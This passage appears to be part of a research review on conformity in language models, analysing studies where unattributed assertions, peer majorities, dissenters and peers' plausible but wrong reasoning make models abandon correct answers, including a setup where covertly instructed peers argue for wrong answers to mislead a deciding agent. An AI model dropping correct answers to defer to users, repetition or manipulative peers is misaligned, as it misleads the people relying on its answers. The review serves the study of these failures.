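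The 66.5% includes changes to wrong answers other than the asserted one, because Hu and Qu count every change from correct to wrong. When the six unattributed lines asserted the model's own correct answer, it still switched to a wrong one 25.7% of the time. The lines can't have persuaded it to switch, so being asked again after a block of odd text must itself cause these models to change some answers. If 25.7% is the better baseline, the asserted answer accounts for about 40 percentage points.

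Lucky guesses also inflate the rates, since the models got only about 46% of the questions right at first and a guess is easier to overturn. But guessing can't be the main explanation, because the unattributed lines overturned correct answers in 52% to 70% of cases even when the model had given those answers a probability above 99%.

### Why the effect looks informational

Hu and Qu varied the text to find out what the models were responding to. When they worded each of the six lines differently, the rate of harmful revisions was still 65.9%, so the models were not just reacting to one repeated sentence. The rate fell only to 60.7% when the lines asserted a randomly chosen wrong option instead of the most tempting one, but it fell to 15.2% when they asserted an option that did not exist, such as E on a question with options A to D.

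Hu and Qu also hid the options and let Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answer freely. Harmful revisions reached 75.4%, but the baseline was also high in this format, where a request to double-check alone overturned about 49% of correct answers. The assertion added 26.5 percentage points to that, and the expert panel only another 2.1.

In the most informative control, Hu and Qu kept six identical lines and changed a short label identifying their source. They ran it on the same two models with questions from two of the datasets.

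| Label on the six lines | Harmful revisions |
|---|---|
| None | 97.0% |
| A person | 91.5% |
| A database | 85.3% |
| An expert | 98.7% |
| A retrieved reference | 98.9% |
| An unrelated random string | 52.0% |

In a similar test on all six models, the harmful revision rate was 80.4% with a retrieved reference, about the same as with the expert panel. The rate was 74.8% with an unknown webpage and 67.7% with a corrupted log.

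Hu and Qu conclude that most of the effect is informational. Normative influence needs someone whose approval is at stake, and the no-source prompt mentions nobody. Attributing the text to a document also had as much effect as attributing it to a panel of professors, although a document cannot disapprove of anyone. And the models responded less when the label gave them a reason to ignore the text. This is roughly what we would expect if the models treat the text as evidence and use the source to decide how much weight to give it.

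The conclusion is reasonable for the no-source condition, but it may not hold for prompts with peers. The experiment shows that the text alone can change an answer. When a group is also present, a model could respond to both the text and the group, and either might be enough to change the answer. Subtracting the no-source rate from the rate with peers measures the effect of the peers only if the two effects are additive, which nobody has established.

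### Repetition without belief

A third possibility, neither informational nor normative, is that seeing "B" several times makes "B" a more probable next token, even if the model does not use the repetition as evidence that B is correct.

Hu and Qu's controls do less to rule out copying than they seem to. The reworded lines still name the option letter every time, so a model could still copy it. The test with the nonexistent option, E, cannot detect copying because Hu and Qu calculated probabilities only over the options that existed, and so did not measure how likely the model was to answer E.

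The random-string label is better evidence, because it cut harmful revisions from 97.0% to 52.0% while the six lines stayed the same. Copying alone therefore can't explain the higher figure. But 52.0% is still high for text that the prompt describes as random and unrelated. In another of Hu and Qu's experiments, with the same models and datasets, neutral reminders overturned only 11.3% of correct answers. Either something like copying causes many of the remaining revisions, or the models often disregarded the label and treated the lines as a hint.

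That other experiment compared repeating one unattributed line up to six times with having the same number of named speakers each state the answer once.

| Harmful revisions | 1 line | 2 lines | 3 lines | 6 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same line repeated | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
| Different speakers | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

A single bare line giving a wrong answer overturned more correct answers than six people who agreed. Hu and Qu therefore warn against counting agreeing sources as independent votes. Repeating the line made it less effective, but the share of answers overturned should have risen if the models counted each repetition as further evidence, or if each one made copying more likely. Hu and Qu suggest that one line looks like a concise hint while six identical ones look like tampering. When the answer came from different speakers, two overturned more correct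 answers than one, a third added almost nothing, and six overturned fewer than two.

The percentages depend heavily on the prompt. With the same two models and datasets, six bare lines overturned 74.7% of correct answers in this experiment and 97.0% in the comparison of labels. This 22-point gap is larger than the effect of the expert panel in the main test.

Repetition seems to matter more when a model has no answer of its own. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave tables of facts about invented people, places and products to 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. When two tables disagreed on one fact, such as a person's nationality, most models preferred the version attributed to a government agency over the one attributed to a social media user.

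Schuster and colleagues then strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how far the models' preference moved. Adding an identical table from a second user moved it by 33.9 percentage points on average. Showing the first user's table twice moved it by 30.0 points, although this added no new source. Naming both users above a single table moved it by only 6.2 points. In both versions where the table appeared twice, all 13 models came to prefer the social media answer.

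Most of the apparent influence of a majority therefore came from a second copy of the same answer. This supports the suspicion raised by Zhu and colleagues' result that an organiser's one-sentence report of a unanimous majority was much less persuasive than a list of individual answers. Being swayed by the second copy is also hard to describe as good use of evidence, since the same user posting the same table twice adds no new evidence.

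Being swayed by repeated answers could still be a bad use of evidence. People tend to rate a claim as more true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested whether repetition specifically makes models rate a statement as more true or raises their ratings of it in every respect. They had four small models read five simulated news feeds that all contained the same statement. The models then rated this statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment.

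Repetition affected the four models differently. Gemma-3-4B rated repeated statements higher specifically for truth, which is the illusory truth effect. Qwen2.5-7B rated them higher on every quality, as if repetition made them generally more attractive. Llama-3.1-8B rated them slightly higher for truth but lower for other qualities, and repetition did not affect GPT-5-nano's truth ratings. One account of repetition is therefore unlikely to fit all models. In Hu and Qu's main test, unattributed lines moved Qwen2.5-7B more than any other model. This fits the idea that its revisions did not depend entirely on belief, but the two experiments are too different for this to be more than a hint.

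### A line without a speaker still has an author

A model may still attribute the text to someone after the names are deleted. Chat models usually receive such text as part of a user's message, so a model could read "The answer is B" as the user's opinion, written to correct a mistake. The sentence also looks like an entry from an answer key, so the model could read it as coming from someone who knows the answer.

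This would explain why a single line with no source was so much more effective than one named speaker, since adding a name turns a flat statement of fact into one person's opinion. It would also make the no-source condition a less clean test of informational influence, because models may defer to users for the same reasons that they are sycophantic. Part of the no-source effect would then be social, coming from the user instead of the peers.

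Hu and Qu answer that lines presented as a reference, a webpage or a log had at least as strong an effect as bare lines, so the effect does not depend on an implied speaker. The corrupted log is the strongest case, since few readers would treat it as an authority. But a user who pastes a log into a question may still seem to endorse its contents.

When a model explains a revision without mentioning other speakers, that is weak evidence that they didn't influence it. When Hu and Qu asked models to justify harmful revisions made without a source, only 2.9% of the answers mentioned other people or a consensus, and 95.0% argued from the content of the question. Even after the expert panel, which clearly increased the number of revisions, only 22.5% mentioned people.

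### More peers

Most research on group size has kept the peers in the prompt and increased their number. Much of it draws on social impact theory, which the psychologist Bibb Latané proposed in 1981. According to the theory, the influence of other people on a person depends on their strength (such as status or expertise), their immediacy (closeness in space, time or relationship) and their number. Latané proposed a power law for the number N:

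impact = s × Nᵗ

Here s is a scaling constant and t is below one, so each additional person adds less than the one before. If t is 0.5, four people have twice the impact of one, and it takes sixteen to double it again.

In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) tested the theory on twelve open-weight models that can read images. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Ovis and Mistral families and had 3 to 34 billion parameters. In one task, they had to match a line to a reference line, as in Asch's experiment. In the other two, they had to match a colour or a number of dots. Each image had two options, and the researchers kept only images that the model always judged correctly by itself. The prompt then reported wrong replies from up to ten earlier participants, in varied phrases such as "I'm going with B".

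All the models yielded to some extent. In most of them, the probability of a wrong answer kept rising as the number of participants grew to ten, in some cases almost to certainty. In a few of the larger models, it levelled off after three or four participants, as it does in people. Models also yielded more when the options were harder to tell apart, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B on the colour task. Yielding did not depend consistently on how strongly the model favoured the correct option when it answered alone.

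The results also supported the other two parts of the theory. Models yielded more when the participants were scientists, judges or police officers, and less when they were children or chatbots. They also yielded less, by up to about 30%, when participants were described as several metres away or as having answered several minutes earlier.

Social impact theory predicts how much influence a group has but not why, so its success here doesn't favour normative or informational influence. More participants provide more evidence as well as more pressure. A good reasoner would also show diminishing returns if the participants were likely to share their errors. Copying could also explain the results, because each additional participant added another mention of the wrong letter, and Bellina and colleagues did not test the same replies without attributing them to anyone.

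Copying cannot explain the effect of status, because the replies were the same whether they came from judges or children. Children may well be less accurate, so trusting them less is sensible. But police officers and judges have no special skill at matching colours, so the extra weight the models gave them looks more like deference to rank than an estimate of accuracy. The students in Schöbel and colleagues' study gave similar extra weight to the medical director.

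Larger groups do not always have more influence on newer models. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model it tested conformed, but that ten participants rarely had much more influence than five and often had less. The answer itself mattered more than the size of the group. The models readily adopted an answer close to their own but almost never adopted one far from it. A Bayesian reasoner would also need more evidence to accept an answer it found implausible. Hu and Qu's small models, however, followed a random wrong option almost as often as a tempting one.

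### One dissenter

In Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the correct answer made people much less likely to follow the majority. The ally both weakens the evidence that the majority is right and makes it easier to disagree.

Bellina and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Making one reply in five correct clearly reduced yielding, and an even split almost eliminated it. They take this as a sign that the model responds to social disagreement and not just to the design of the prompt. But changing two of ten replies from B to A also reduces the number of Bs from ten to eight, and it weakens the evidence for B by cutting the vote margin from ten to six. Explanations based on social disagreement, letter counts and evidence therefore all predict less yielding.

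A dissenter who gives a different wrong answer is more informative, because it breaks the majority's unanimity without putting the correct answer in the prompt. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested both kinds of dissenter on 23 open-weight models of 14 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows how often the models replaced a correct answer with the majority's wrong answer on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without offering options.

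| Peers in the prompt | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 11.2% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong, one correct | 15.3% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong, all agreeing | 22.8% | 71.0% |

The correct dissenter lowered the rate by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16.1 on SimpleQA. When the dissenter gave another wrong answer instead, the models kept only 1.5 points more of their correct answers on MMLU and 0.1 on SimpleQA than they did with four peers in agreement. If the benefit came from having company in dissent, the wrong dissenter should have helped more. The benefit seems to come from the presence of the correct answer, either as evidence or as text. Hussain and Nielbo did not include a no-source condition that could separate these two explanations.

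Zhu and colleagues had found that a wrong dissenter did reduce conformity, mainly in the models that conformed most. Hussain and Nielbo's results are compatible with this, because their averages also hide differences between models. On MMLU, the wrong dissenter made 14 of the 23 models keep fewer correct answers, so some of the other nine must have kept considerably more. Without any dissenter, the models' rates on MMLU ranged from 1.8% for Yi-1.5-34B to 83.7% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

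One correct peer does not always reduce conformity. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested twelve models against seven peers and found that changing one peer's answer from wrong to correct barely changed average conformity, which was 14.1% compared with 13.3%. Larger models conformed slightly less, but five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters conformed more, including Qwen2.5-7B, whose rate rose by 9.6 points. An increase is hard to explain by evidence, pressure or copying, since a correct peer should weaken all three.

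### Thresholds

Researchers can vary the size of a majority without repeating its answer by stating the size as a percentage. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 45 yes-or-no questions about green energy, mandatory vaccination and responsible AI. In the prompt, they gave the model its supposed earlier answer and the percentage of its ten peers that had answered the opposite, then asked for a final answer.

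The share of changed answers followed an S-shaped curve. It stayed low while few peers disagreed, rose steeply around a threshold and then levelled off. Gemini generally needed more than 70% of its peers to disagree before it changed its answer half the time. GPT-4o-mini, which Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested on a subset of the questions, needed only 40–50%.

A reasoner that adds up evidence from its peers would also produce an S-shaped curve, so the shape alone does not show a social tipping point. Each peer who changes sides shifts the log-odds by the same amount, and equal steps in log-odds give an S-shaped curve when converted to probabilities. The threshold then depends on the model's initial confidence and the weight it gives its peers' answers. Suppose it treats each peer as right 60% of the time. If seven of ten disagree with it, the margin of four multiplies the odds against its answer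 by 1.5⁴, or about 5. A model that started at 84% confidence would fall to about 50%, so Gemini's threshold could arise without any pressure to conform.

GPT-4o-mini's threshold is harder to explain in this way, because at 40% disagreement most peers still support the model's stated answer. But Mehdizadeh and Hilbert had assigned that answer, and the model may have preferred the other one from the start. Gemini's thresholds show such a preference on questions about values in the green energy set. Gemini switched from "yes" to "no" at 85% disagreement, but from "no" to "yes" at only 63%. If the log-odds formula holds, the stated earlier answer had about as much influence as five peers, and Gemini's own preference for "yes" had about as much as two.

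The questions also differ in whether peers could know the answer. Peers' views are some evidence about whether green energy is a good investment, but hardly any about what a model values or intends to do. Averaged over both directions, Gemini's threshold in the green energy set was about 69% for beliefs, 74% for values and 80% for intentions. It yielded a little sooner on beliefs, where peers' answers could be evidence, but it also yielded on values and intentions.

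That might be normative influence, or the model might follow any large percentage next to an answer. It can't have been copying a repeated letter, because the prompt did not list individual replies. But Mehdizadeh and Hilbert had no control that gave the same numbers without the peers. Such a control could tell the model that 75% of ten thousand coin tosses had come up "no", to test whether it follows the percentage even when nobody held that opinion.

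## Whether peers' reasons matter beyond their answers

In most of the experiments so far, peers stated their positions without giving reasons. Developers who run several models together often let them exchange reasons too, as in multi-agent debate, where several model instances read one another's answers and arguments over one or more rounds before giving a final answer. If models treat this exchange as evidence, reasons should change some answers that positions alone do not, and good reasons should change more answers than bad ones.

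### Three second answers to one question

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated the effect of reasons from that of stances in a debate between five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The five agents first answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, without seeing one another's answers. They disagreed on 1,040 of them. Each agent then reconsidered each of these questions, which makes 5,200 cases, under three parallel conditions:

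- With no peers, the prompt contained only the question and the agent's own first answer.
- With stances, it also listed the other four agents' answers.
- With reasons, it listed their answers and the reasoning behind them.

The agents changed their answer in 37.0% of cases with no peers, 46.9% when peers gave their stances, and 50.6% when peers gave reasons. The standard two-answer test has no condition without peers, so researchers using it would have attributed all of the 46.9% to the peers.

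Each case started from the same first answer in all three conditions, so Hao and colleagues could sort the cases by the least it took to change the agent's answer. A case counts as a reconsideration change if the agent changed its answer with no peers, whatever it did in the other conditions. Excluding these leaves 3,277 cases. In 960 of them, the agent adopted a peer's answer when it saw peers' stances, and in another 487 it did so only when it also saw their reasons. In 143 it moved to an answer that no peer had given, and in 1,687 it never changed its answer.

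| What changed the answer | Cases | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration alone | 1,923 | about 450 | about 730 | about 740 |
| Peers' stances | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Peers' reasons, but not stances alone | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Reasons therefore changed some answers that stances had not. Stances account for two-thirds of the changes attributed to peers, but the order of sorting favours them, because a change counts under stances if either stances or reasons would have caused it. A competent peer's answer is evidence even without reasons, so the 960 cases do not measure social pressure. For the same reason, changes on stance alone cannot be equated with normative influence and changes due to reasons with informational influence, as they were in an earlier version of the paper.

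Chance is a more serious problem. Hao and colleagues ran GPT-4o at temperature 0, a setting meant to make its output repeatable. But when they asked it each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, three times in identical words, its answers were inconsistent for 31% of them. An agent that kept its answer in the single run with no peers might therefore have changed it in another such run. Because its peers were copies of the same model, its new answer would often have matched one of theirs. The counts show signs of this, since at least 81 of the 295 agents that gave up a correct answer after seeing only stances did not adopt a peer's wrong answer when they also saw reasons. Either the reasons reassured them or the outcome varied by chance. A second run with no peers would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

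The 37% figure for GPT-4o also applies only to questions on which copies of the model had already disagreed, and it depends on the wording of the request. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o changed 16.7% of its answers when prompted to reconsider the question, but only 8.8% when prompted to answer again. The rate varies even more between models. On the MMLU-Pro questions where their own copies disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers with no peers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 48% when it saw peers' stances, so seeing them apparently made it less likely to change its answers.

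### Correction needs a correct peer

Only 30% of the 487 changes that required reasons were corrections. This does not by itself show that debate failed, because a change can also be from one wrong answer to another. The earlier version of the paper described peer influence as predominantly harmful and counted 63.6% of the 960 stance-only changes as harmful, but that figure includes changes between wrong answers. Among the stance-only changes, corrections outnumbered losses of a correct answer by 349 to 295.

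Whether an agent changes toward or away from the correct answer depends heavily on its peers' answers. On these questions, only 37% of first answers were correct. Of the 1,811 agents that began with a wrong answer and kept it in the condition without peers, 891 had no peer with the correct answer to adopt, and only 205 had a majority of correct peers. An agent that starts out correct always has at least one wrong peer to follow, because the test includes only questions on which the agents disagreed.

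To test this directly, Hao and colleagues took 250 agents with wrong answers, each on a different question, and varied only the stances of the four peers. At first, three peers chose one wrong answer and the fourth chose a different wrong answer. The researchers then switched the fourth peer to the correct answer, and in later steps switched more of the peers. The agents' accuracy rose with each step. The questions and the agents' first answers stayed the same, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the rise.

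Correct peers also make agents less likely to adopt a wrong answer, though small models may need many of them. *LLMs Trust Their Own* varied how many of seven peers were correct. In four models with at least 27 billion parameters, conformity to the wrong answer fell steadily from 7.1% with no correct peers to 0.2% with five. In six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, it was 10.4% with none, 11.5% with two, and 2.9% with four, when most peers were correct.

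In Hao and colleagues' debate, reading peers' reasons improved individual agents' accuracy more than reconsidering alone, but it did not improve the majority vote any further. On the 1,040 disputed questions, average accuracy was 36.9% at first, 42.2% after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after reading peers' reasons. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was correct 76.2% of the time at first and 77.4% after either form of reconsideration. An agent that joins an already correct majority raises average accuracy without changing the vote, and in other cases the groups that peers correct can be offset by the groups they mislead. Exchanging reasons used 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone.

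### Whether models are easier to mislead than to correct

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) reach a less favourable view of peers in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*. They gave four small open-weight models 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then showed them the answers of six scripted peers, without reasons. In the mixed condition, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Harmful revisions rose from 15.6% in the mixed condition to 62.9% when all six peers agreed on one wrong answer. Beneficial revisions rose only from 32.7% to 51.5% when all six agreed on the correct answer.

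| Model | Harmful, mixed peers | Harmful, all wrong | Beneficial, mixed peers | Beneficial, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |

Qu and colleagues suggest that a stance without reasons can make a model doubt a correct answer but doesn't help it solve a question it got wrong, and that the questions a model gets wrong are harder to begin with. But the mixed condition used as a baseline already favors the correct answer by three votes to one. When all six peers choose the wrong option, it goes from two votes behind to six ahead, a shift of eight. When all six choose the correct answer, its lead over the model's own wrong answer grows from two votes to six, a shift of only four.

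If each vote counts equally on the log-odds scale, the harmful effect should be twice as large as the beneficial one, or up to three times as large on questions with more than four options. In Qu and colleagues' regression, wrong peers multiplied the odds of a harmful revision by 28.5, and correct peers multiplied the odds of a beneficial one by 5.2. The logarithms of these numbers are 3.3 and 1.6, so the harmful effect is about twice as large on the log-odds scale, although Qu and colleagues describe it as five times as large. The choice of baseline may therefore explain the whole difference.

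The rates under unanimous peers avoid this problem, and three of the four models did give up correct answers more often than they accepted correct ones from peers. However, larger models show the reverse. Faced with four unanimous peers, Hussain and Nielbo's 23 models gave up a correct answer for the peers' wrong one on 22.8% of MMLU questions, but replaced a wrong answer with the peers' correct one on 59.6%. The corresponding rates were 54.8% and 70.0% on GPQA, and 71.0% and 94.3% on SimpleQA. The models therefore made more of these corrections on GPQA and SimpleQA, where they knew least, than on MMLU. They should have made fewer if harder questions limited what peers could do.

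Hao and colleagues also found that beneficial adoption was more common when they compared agents with equal support, meaning that the same number of peers shared their first answer. The next table groups agents by that number, out of four peers. It excludes agents that changed their answer with no peers present and agents that were wrong and had no correct peer.

| Peers who shared the agent's answer | Correct agents misled, stances | Correct agents misled, reasons | Wrong agents corrected, stances | Wrong agents corrected, reasons |
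|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 95.9% | 60.1% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 61.3% | 47.9% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 24.9% | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 6.5% | 18.9% | 14.8% |

When each row has the same weight for correct and wrong agents, peers' stances misled about 24% of correct agents and corrected 33% of wrong ones, while peers' reasons misled 32% and corrected 40%. Wrong agents were corrected more often than correct agents were misled, except among agents that no peer supported. There, a correct agent faces four wrong peers who may all agree, while a wrong agent may face only one correct peer among its four opponents.

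These results conflict less than they seem to. A model that is usually right has many correct answers that peers could change and few wrong ones, so wrong peers can do more total damage than correct peers do good, even if each wrong answer is easier to change. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) shows this in open-ended answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. An agent endorsed a false answer 14.2% of the time with no peers, 9.0% after correct peers and 32.6% after wrong ones. Wrong peers moved the rate by more (18.4 points, against 5.2 for correct peers), but correct peers removed 37% of the original errors, while wrong peers turned a net 21% of the good answers into errors.

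Neither direction shows that the models recognised the correct answer. In Qu and colleagues' test, models that had started with a wrong answer adopted their peers' answer in 56.8% of cases when the peers agreed on a different wrong answer, and slightly less often when the peers agreed on the correct one.

Hao and colleagues' table also shows that reasons mattered most to agents that were already outnumbered, whether those agents were right or wrong. When three peers agreed with a wrong agent and one peer gave the correct answer, the agent accepted the correct answer in 51 of 270 cases if the peers gave only their stances, and in 40 if all the peers gave reasons. The drop may be due to chance, but the result gives no sign that one good argument can outweigh several bad ones. Some of the overall pattern might appear even without peers, because an agent that stands alone usually holds an answer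 that GPT-4o rarely gives and is less likely to repeat.

### Reasons for a wrong answer

Natural debates cannot show what makes a reason effective, because the answers and the arguments vary together. Hao and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with a single peer, who always defended the same wrong answer to a given question. They changed only what the peer offered in support of it:

- With a stance, the peer gave just the answer.
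- With an assertion, it added that the answer was correct.
- With empty reasoning, it argued in general terms that could apply to any question, for instance that the option fits the overall context and that nothing clearly rules it out.
- With plausible wrong reasoning, it gave a specific but mistaken argument about the question.

One of the plausible arguments was about GARCH(1,1), a standard model of how the volatility of financial returns changes over time. According to the argument, the model captures the tendency of bad news to raise volatility more than good news does, but not the frequency of extreme returns. The opposite is true. An expert would notice the error, but the argument uses the right concepts and looks like a derivation.

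The experiment covered 500 cases from 100 questions. The prompt told the model that its own earlier answer had been the correct one. The table shows how often three models then adopted the peer's wrong answer.

| Support for the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Empty reasoning | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
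| Plausible wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Adding vague, empty reasoning to a peer's wrong answer affected the three models differently. Compared with the bare answer, it raised adoption by 13.4 percentage points in GPT-4o, lowered it by 12.0 in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and made no clear difference in Qwen3-Plus. Plausible but wrong reasoning led to higher adoption than empty reasoning in all three models, by 8.8 points in GPT-4o, 25.4 in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 18.0 in Qwen3-Plus.

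The absolute rates are a poor guide to ordinary debates. Hao and colleagues chose questions on which an agent had already dropped a correct answer after reading peers' reasons, so GPT-4o is easily misled on them. The earlier answer in the prompt was also often fictitious. In 193 of the 500 cases, GPT-4o had actually begun with the answer that the peer defended. It rarely returned to that answer on its own, choosing it only 8.2% of the time in a similar run with no peer, but the peer had less to overcome. The other two models received the same cases, which Hao and colleagues had not selected for those models' weaknesses, and this may be why a bare stance moved them so much less.

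The texts also differed in length, which may matter in itself. The empty reasoning was about 130 tokens longer than the assertion, and the plausible reasoning was about 100 tokens longer than the empty reasoning. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, had one of five peers argue for a wrong answer at lengths from one sentence to three paragraphs. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the longest arguments lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B by three to four points compared with the shortest. They lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B by about ten points on the questions whose text settles the answer, but hardly at all on the ambiguous ones. Longer arguments can also contain more claims, so this result does not isolate the effect of length. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, length cannot explain why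 DeepSeek-V4-Flash resisted the empty text, but it could have contributed to the effect of the plausible one.

The effect of empty reasoning on GPT-4o changed between versions of the experiment. An early version used 145 cases in which GPT-4o had kept the correct answer against a bare stance. Empty reasoning led it to the wrong answer in 29.7% of them, which suggested that the mere form of an argument could sway GPT-4o when a bare stance could not. But when Hao and colleagues reran the same cases with new prompts and texts, the bare stance moved GPT-4o in 45.5% of them and empty reasoning in 50.3%. Much of the apparent resistance had been due to luck or wording, and selecting cases for it had exaggerated what empty reasoning added. In another run, with 500 cases, empty reasoning added only two percentage points to the effect of a stance. Plausible wrong reasoning was more effective than empty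 reasoning in every version.

Hu and Qu included a no-source condition for bare answers, but Hao and colleagues did not include one for arguments, so the plausible text might have been just as effective if the prompt had attributed it to nobody. Still, all three models responded to more than a peer's disagreement, since a text with specific claims about the question influenced them more than one without any. This points to informational influence, because those claims looked like evidence.

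### Reasons and sound reasons

The specific claims were false, however, so the models that seemed most responsive to argument were responding to bad arguments. Debate is a way of finding the truth only if models are sensitive to whether the reasons they hear are sound. An agent that accepts any plausible derivation will learn from a competent peer, but it will also be misled by one that argues fluently for a wrong answer. Hao and colleagues' experiment cannot show how much an argument's soundness affects the models' responses, because it had no condition in which the peer gave a sound argument for the correct answer.

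Models also have trouble when their only task is to judge arguments. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) had models rate arguments for and against oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a proposed US immigration law. The original human study had classified each argument as strong or weak. Only o3-mini and Mistral 4 Small gave ratings that partly matched this classification on drilling, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash did on the DREAM Act. But a strong argument in a political survey isn't necessarily valid, so models might do better on questions with a provable answer.

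Logic puzzles make such a test possible. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used puzzles about knights (who always tell the truth), knaves (who always lie) and spies (who may do either). Agents worked in teams, usually of three, to infer each character's role from the characters' statements. They first proposed a full solution, then debated one character at a time, and each agent could revise its judgment after hearing the others.

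Debate raised the share of four-character puzzles that teams solved from 17% to 69%, and the share of eight-character puzzles from 3% to 36%. Agents that began a round in a correct majority ended it with the correct answer more than 97% of the time. Agents that began in a wrong majority seldom recovered. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended such rounds with the correct answer 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0%, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so 3.6% of the time in one of its teams.

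Wu and colleagues conclude that majority pressure suppresses correction, but these agents already shared the majority's wrong answer, so they were neither resisting it nor yielding to it. In a team of three, a wrong majority leaves at most one teammate with the correct answer, and sometimes there was none. The low correction rates therefore partly reflect a shortage of correct peers, which also limited correction in Hao and colleagues' debates. The differences between models are harder to explain this way, and suggest that stronger reasoners make better use of a correct argument or find the error by themselves. Wu and colleagues didn't have agents reconsider without peers, so their results can't separate these possibilities or show how much of the large overall gain came from debate.

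To see whether agents followed good arguments, Wu and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the soundness of each rationale from 1 to 4. Agents that acted in line with a rationale rated 3 or 4 ended up correct more than 90% of the time. For agents that did not, the rate was mostly below 55%, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as an exception. This is the best evidence in these studies that sound reasons help, but it is only a correlation. A rater that can solve the puzzle will tend to give high marks to rationales that reach the right conclusion, so the finding may show little more than that agents who accept correct conclusions end up with correct answers.

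### Arguments against numbers

Hussain and Nielbo tested the effects of extra peers and of reasons in the same 23 models, and extra peers had much more influence. On MMLU, going from one wrong peer to four about doubled adoption of their answer, while adding a one-line reason to each of the four peers' answers raised it by a further 2.1 points. Reasons added 0.1 points on GPQA and 3.2 on SimpleQA, compared with 18.3 and 28.5 for the three extra peers. A tone of certainty reduced adoption, by 4.2 points on MMLU, so forceful wording does not explain why peers are persuasive. However, one-line reasons are a weak test of argument, and the peers who gave them all agreed with one another.

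Ko and colleagues varied both the number of wrong peers and the capability of the models that wrote their arguments. One agent read five peers' answers and reasons before making the final decision. Some peers had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer, and the others tried to solve the problem. The deciding agents were Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The questions covered knowledge, social bias and the choice of software tools.

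Most of these models lost little accuracy when one or two peers were wrong, but their accuracy dropped sharply when three of the five argued for a wrong answer. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell below 10% when all five did. Qwen2.5 7B was less robust, and its accuracy declined from the first wrong peer onward. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the arguments. Three wrong peers lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy more when the larger Qwen2.5 14B wrote their arguments, and they lowered the 14B model's accuracy less when the 7B model wrote them. The pattern was similar with one or two wrong peers, so better arguments appear to make both minorities and majorities more persuasive.

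The prompt didn't tell the deciding agent which model had written which text, so the effect came from the texts themselves. But more capable models may write more polished arguments as well as more convincing ones. Style alone had some effect when Ko and colleagues instructed three wrong peers to stress their credibility, use formal logic or appeal to emotion. On ambiguous BBQ questions, each style lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B, by up to seven points. No style made the arguments more effective against Qwen2.5 7B, and on some questions its accuracy rose. The more capable model was thus more responsive to rhetoric, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that capable models respond to reasons because they assess them better. Every peer in these experiments gave reasons, so the experiments can't show how much a majority that gave only answers would have swayed the same agents.

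*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) compared the effect of showing models their peers' answers alone with the effect of adding peers' reasons. Seven models from different companies judged whether computer programs were correct: GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3-max, GLM-5-Turbo, Kimi-K2.6 and Doubao-Seed-1.6. All seven initially agreed on 43.2% of 280 programs. Asking them to look again carefully, without seeing peers' responses, raised this to 83.6%. Showing them the others' verdicts raised it to about 90%, and adding excerpts from the others' reasoning raised it to about 94%. The reasons contributed 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1) of a total increase of about 50 points.

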